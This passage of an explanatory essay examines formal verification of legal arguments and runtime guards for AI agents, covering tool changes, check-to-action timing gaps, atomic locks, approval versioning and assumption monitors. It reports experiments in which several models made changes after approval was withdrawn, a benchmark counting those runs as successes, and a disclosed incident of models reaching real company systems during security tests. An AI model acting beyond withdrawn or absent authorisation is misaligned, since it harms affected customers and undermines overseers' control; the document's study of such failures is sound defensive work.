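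Hsia and colleagues check the encoded laws for contradictions before they add the facts of a case. The bank's original two rules would pass this check because they conflict only for certain customers. If the check finds a contradiction, the model rewrites the formulas until the contradiction disappears. That is the right response to a translation error, but it could also hide a real conflict between two laws. LexGuard instead uses priority rules, such as letting a more specific provision override a general one. These settle many conflicts, but people can disagree about which of two provisions is more specific.

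A solver can't determine which country's law applies either. If Ana's studio in Spain buys from a shop in Taiwan, somebody has to decide which country's rules to load before the check begins. Hsia and colleagues call their system "jurisdiction-agnostic" but tested it only on Taiwanese cases. Using it in another country would require new legal texts, new prompts, new links between clauses and statutes, and changes to the parser. LexGuard covers only statutes, so it couldn't be used without changes in common-law countries, where earlier court decisions are binding.

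### How much of a legal argument can a solver check?

A solver shows whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, which makes the premises easier to challenge. Gong's lawyer could dispute the weight of the drugs or the threshold without guessing why a model chose a sentence. Chen and colleagues defend formalisation on these grounds in their account of L4L. They accept that formulas don't capture the whole meaning of the law and that judges need discretion, but they want judges' choices to be explicit and open to review.

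The argument against reducing legal judgement to solver checks is that lawyers often disagree about which premises to use. If two lawyers disagree about whether a driver was negligent, each can write a formula for the case, and both arguments will pass a solver's check. Legal texts also leave much of their meaning unstated. Wang and colleagues point out that lawyers read a contractual duty as excluding illegal conduct even if the contract doesn't say so. Their two annotators had only to decide what followed strictly from a clause, and they agreed on 81 per cent of pairs.

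The check is still useful despite this objection, but a solver's result should take the conditional form that Ladkin proposed for programs: if these are the facts and this is what the statute means, then the penalty applies. For taxes and capital ratios, the condition is often easy to confirm, and people make their mistakes in the calculation. In negligence cases, most of the work is confirming the condition, so a proof adds little.

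Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the point that needs a lawyer's judgement. When the solver can't determine whether a statement follows from a contract, it would search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question. For the confidentiality clause, one such assumption might be that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and a lawyer could then look for that passage. They haven't yet tested this. The solver would need limits on which assumptions it can add, because the smallest one that settles the question is often the disputed statement itself.

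## Does the guarantee hold when the environment changes?

A proof that a guard applies its rules correctly remains valid as long as nobody changes the guard. The environment assumptions behind the guarantee can become false at any moment. The airline's cancellation guard could then give wrong verdicts without any fault of its own:

- **A tool changes.** The airline's developers redefine the "created" field so that it shows when somebody last edited the booking. A three-month-old booking that the customer edited this morning now looks new, and the guard lets the agent cancel it.
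- **The policy changes.** The airline shortens the free-cancellation period from 24 to 12 hours, but the guard still applies the old limit.
- **A record is stale.** The flight has left, but the status data still lists it as "on time".
- **The state changes between the check and the action.** The flight leaves after the guard has passed the call but before the reservation system carries it out.
- **An effect bypasses the guard.** A nightly clean-up script cancels bookings directly in the database.

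### How often do tools change?

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 515 servers that offer agents tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. By the latest version of these servers, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent. In a separate test of remotely hosted servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent within 12 weeks. Some of the modifications affected only a tool's description, so fewer than a third of the tools may have changed in a way that could mislead a guard.

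Old versions often no longer ran, so Liu and colleagues had a language model write new versions of 123 servers, imitating the kinds of change they had observed. Task scores fell by 13.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated successive versions of a simulated shop and airline. Agents that reused memories from earlier versions often made fewer tool calls but completed fewer tasks. Both studies measured task success, not the accuracy of a monitor's verdicts, but a guard's rules have a similar weakness because people write them for a particular version of the tools.

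If the airline renames the "created" field, the guard can't find it and can refuse the call. But if the airline keeps the name and changes what the field means, the guard continues with a wrong value. Agents have the same difficulty. *Accepted but Wrong* (Kraishan, 2026) reports an experiment in which they flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

One remedy is to check what tools return. Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if they conflict, because He et al. consider the plan's verification unreliable after a conflict. This works only if the postcondition is strict enough. The redefined "created" field still contains a valid past date, so it would satisfy a postcondition that requires only that.

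A stricter check could require that a booking's creation time never changes. The guard would store the first value it received for each booking and compare later values with it. This would reveal the field's new meaning as soon as a customer edited a booking with a stored value, but not for other bookings. For tools that change data, the guard also receives the result only after the change has been made. If the cancellation function cancels the wrong booking, aborting the run prevents further damage but doesn't restore the booking.

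A change in logging can alter a verdict even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Barke and Murali describe an agent that acquires a resource and then lets a sub-agent use it. Depending on the software, the log may show the agent releasing the resource before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. A check against acquiring a resource twice without releasing it could pass on one log and fail on the other.

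### One minute before the limit

Suppose a customer books an uninsured economy ticket at 15:00 on Monday and asks to cancel it on Tuesday afternoon.

| Time on Tuesday | Event | Age of the booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:59 | the agent calculates the age, and the check passes | 23 h 59 min |
| 15:00 | the agent asks the customer to confirm | 24 h |
| 15:02 | the customer confirms, and the airline cancels the booking | 24 h 2 min |

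The check was correct at 14:59, but the stored age didn't increase while the customer was deciding. Soteria's example plan has this weakness because it receives the current time as an input and doesn't update it before cancelling. Tests on *τ²-Bench* couldn't reveal the problem because the policy there sets a fixed current time, so no booking gets older during a conversation.

Whether the cancellation at 15:02 was wrong depends on what the airline means by "within the last 24 hours". If the customer only has to ask in time, the cancellation is correct, and the guard needs a reliable record of when they asked, which no later delay can change. If the cancellation itself must happen in time, the guard has to check the age again when the cancellation takes effect.

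*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes MasuGate, which handles both immediate and delayed actions. MasuGate takes the time from the service that holds the records, not from the agent. For an immediate action, it uses the time it accepted the request. If an action has been waiting for a person's approval, MasuGate applies the policy again with a new time. So if a supervisor received the customer's request at 14:59 and approved it at 15:02, MasuGate would refuse it under the 24-hour rule.

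The airline could also put an expiry time on the result of the check, such as "eligible until 15:00 on Tuesday", and have the reservation system reject the result after that. This works for the age of a booking because the airline knows in advance when the 24 hours will end. It doesn't know exactly when a flight will leave, so for "no flight has left" it can only limit how old the result may be, for example to two minutes, and the flight could still leave within that time.

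### Joining the check to the action

Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use" and have studied it in ordinary software for decades. A language model makes the gap longer because the model has to read one result and write the next call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) combined pairs of tool calls into one, which cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in a simulated workplace chat system. Together with rewritten prompts and a monitor for risky pairs of calls, this reduced the share of GPT-4o's runs with such a vulnerability from 12 to 8 per cent. A gap of 0.07 seconds is much harder for an attacker to exploit, but the environment can still change within it.

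The gap closes only if the check and the action are atomic, as they were for Ana's spending limit. For a cancellation, the reservation system would lock the booking's records, check the conditions, cancel the booking and release the lock. Every other program that changes those records must use the same lock.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) shows why a second check alone isn't enough. In its experiment, one session read a file and queued a change for approval. Another session then updated the file. When the approval arrived, the software confirmed that the user, file path, operation type and permission were still valid, then overwrote the newer version. Comparing the file's version numbers first would have detected this update, but another could have arrived between the comparison and the write.

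Peng and Wu tested MasuGate with 256 operations that competed for a shared budget, of which only 50 could validly go through. When a program looked up the spending and passed it to Cedar with each request, an average of 80.8 operations went through, and up to 31 in a single run were wrongly authorised. As with Ana's two purchases, the spending figures were out of date by the time the money moved. MasuGate let exactly 50 through. So did a single lock on the whole system, but that also makes unrelated operations wait. Peng and Wu designed the test to produce conflicts, so it doesn't show how often conflicts occur in practice.

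An atomic check protects only the records, so an aircraft can still leave while a lock stops another program from recording its departure. To prevent this, the airline would have to tie the departure to the records, for example by closing the passenger list in the same system before the aircraft may leave.

The facts may also belong to separate services with no common lock. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the approval service issue a single-use reservation for one exact action. The service that holds the record then uses up the reservation and makes the change in one atomic step. The reservation remains usable until it expires, even if the approver changes their mind. If it lasts 30 seconds and each service's clock is within one second of the true time, an approval could take effect up to 32 seconds after the approval service issued the reservation.

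These gaps exist in products that people use. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In five of them, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. For example, after a user approved a command to run a script, the agent OpenClaw would run it even if the script had changed after the approval.

### Do agents notice the change themselves?

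Santos-Grueiro also tested five models on tasks in which an approval or another necessary fact changed partway through. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many of 36 runs without a check on the agent's final action ended with a change that was no longer authorised.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
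| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The fifth model, Claude Fable 5, made unauthorised changes in 17 of 22 runs without a signal and in none of 23 with a notice. Its provider's filters blocked the other runs. A timely notice was very effective with the stronger models. The status tool helped only if the model used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did after the change in 34 of 36 runs. An atomic check prevented every unauthorised change, as its design guarantees.

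A benchmark may not detect these errors. In three tasks from the original *τ-bench*, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent's first change to the database. Four of the models made the change anyway in all three tasks, and the benchmark counted every run as a success because it checked only the final state of the database.

### What can version numbers do?

If each revision of the policy has a number, a guard can detect that an approval was issued under an older revision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rejecting such approvals and re-evaluating the request from the beginning. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a relevant change in the policy or the observed state suspends the whole run until the system reauthorises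 the run.

Each approval must also stay matched to the version it covers. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. Somebody edits the ticket, creating version 8, and approval 4 covers that version until the approver withdraws the approval. If a guard checks separately whether an approval is active and whether an approved version is current, approval 3 could satisfy the first check and approval 4 the second. Both checks would pass even though nobody currently approves a change to version 8.

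*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two signatures before a policy change that allows more can take effect. A change that allows less takes effect immediately, on the grounds that a refusal creates no new security risk. A refusal can still harm a customer, however. If the airline shortens the cancellation period to 12 hours, people who have already booked may keep their right to 24. The guard must then apply the version in force when each customer booked rather than the latest one.

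A version check can also be too strict. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a guard that at first required an authorisation's identifier to stay the same. Its developers then found that the software could issue an equivalent authorisation under a new identifier, which the guard would have rejected unnecessarily. Conversely, a version check misses a change in a tool's behaviour if the tool's developer doesn't change the version number.

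Revised policies also need new formal rules. *PolicyBank* (2026) extends *τ-bench* with related tasks that test whether an agent adapts to a policy update. A guard with fixed rules can't adapt, so somebody has to translate the new policy and check the translation. The airline must decide whether the guard should apply the old rules or hold the affected calls until that work is finished.

### Monitoring the assumptions

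A separate monitor can test some of the assumptions while the agent works. For example, the airline could compare its status data with the airport's record of departures and stop automatic cancellations if the two differ by more than five minutes. The comparison needs an independent source. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) points out that a system can return the same wrong answer every time, so getting the same answer twice doesn't show that it is right.

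In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. A false assumption about the environment led to this access. According to the company's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected.

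A simple assumption monitor for such a test would try to contact an outside address before each run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeded. But a failed attempt wouldn't prove that every other route was closed.

When a necessary fact is missing, the safest response is usually to refuse. Santos-Grueiro's system stops an action if required evidence is missing, and reports missing evidence separately from outdated evidence. But if the airline's status feed failed for two hours, the guard would refuse every cancellation during the outage, and some customers would pass the 24-hour limit while waiting. Recording when each customer asked would let staff deal with those cases later. Refusal also depends on the guard detecting that a fact is missing, and it can't distinguish an old record from a new one without a timestamp.

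These measures don't help if an action can bypass the guard. Peng and Wu say that MasuGate's guarantee covers direct database writes and administrative scripts only if those writes and scripts follow the same rules for shared data. The airline can reduce this risk by giving only the guarded service permission to cancel bookings. The nightly script would then have to send its requests through the guard too.

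### From one service to the open world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan for giving similar guarantees for AI systems that act far beyond a single service. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that others can check. For the airline, W would be part of the world model, and R would be the safety specification.

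Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is about symbols, not the world. He argued that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. This is close to Smith's argument about the radar station at Thule, applied to a much larger model.

The proposal's defenders reply that a world model needs to cover only what matters for the safety specification, and that it can allow for a range of outcomes where the details are unknown. The airline could assume that its status data are at most 45 minutes late and that no flight leaves more than 15 minutes early, which is much more likely to be true than that the data are current. For a flight due at 14:40, a guard with no other information would then refuse cancellations from 14:25. But a passenger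 whose flight leaves three hours late couldn't cancel in the meantime, although the policy allows it.

The reply is convincing for the airline because the extra caution has few drawbacks. It is less convincing for an AI system that gives advice to millions of people. If the model of those people allowed for everything they might do with the advice, the verifier could prove little, but a narrower model could omit the reaction that causes harm.

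Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the proposal through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme whose intended applications include electricity grids. Engineers already have good models of grids, so success there would not answer Dickson's objection about bodies and societies.

The machine-checked proofs from 2026 described here also concern bounded systems. Santos-Grueiro's proofs cover approvals and versioned records. They assume that the policy lists every relevant fact and that no change bypasses the guarded service, and they leave out crashes and changes to the policy. The proofs for Tether cover abstract operations on files, and the system's stated scope excludes some of what a computer can do. Both include small versions of the proposal's three parts, but they model only records and files that people designed to be regular. They are good evidence that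 the approach can work for services of that kind, but very weak evidence that it can work where an action's effects depend on how people respond.
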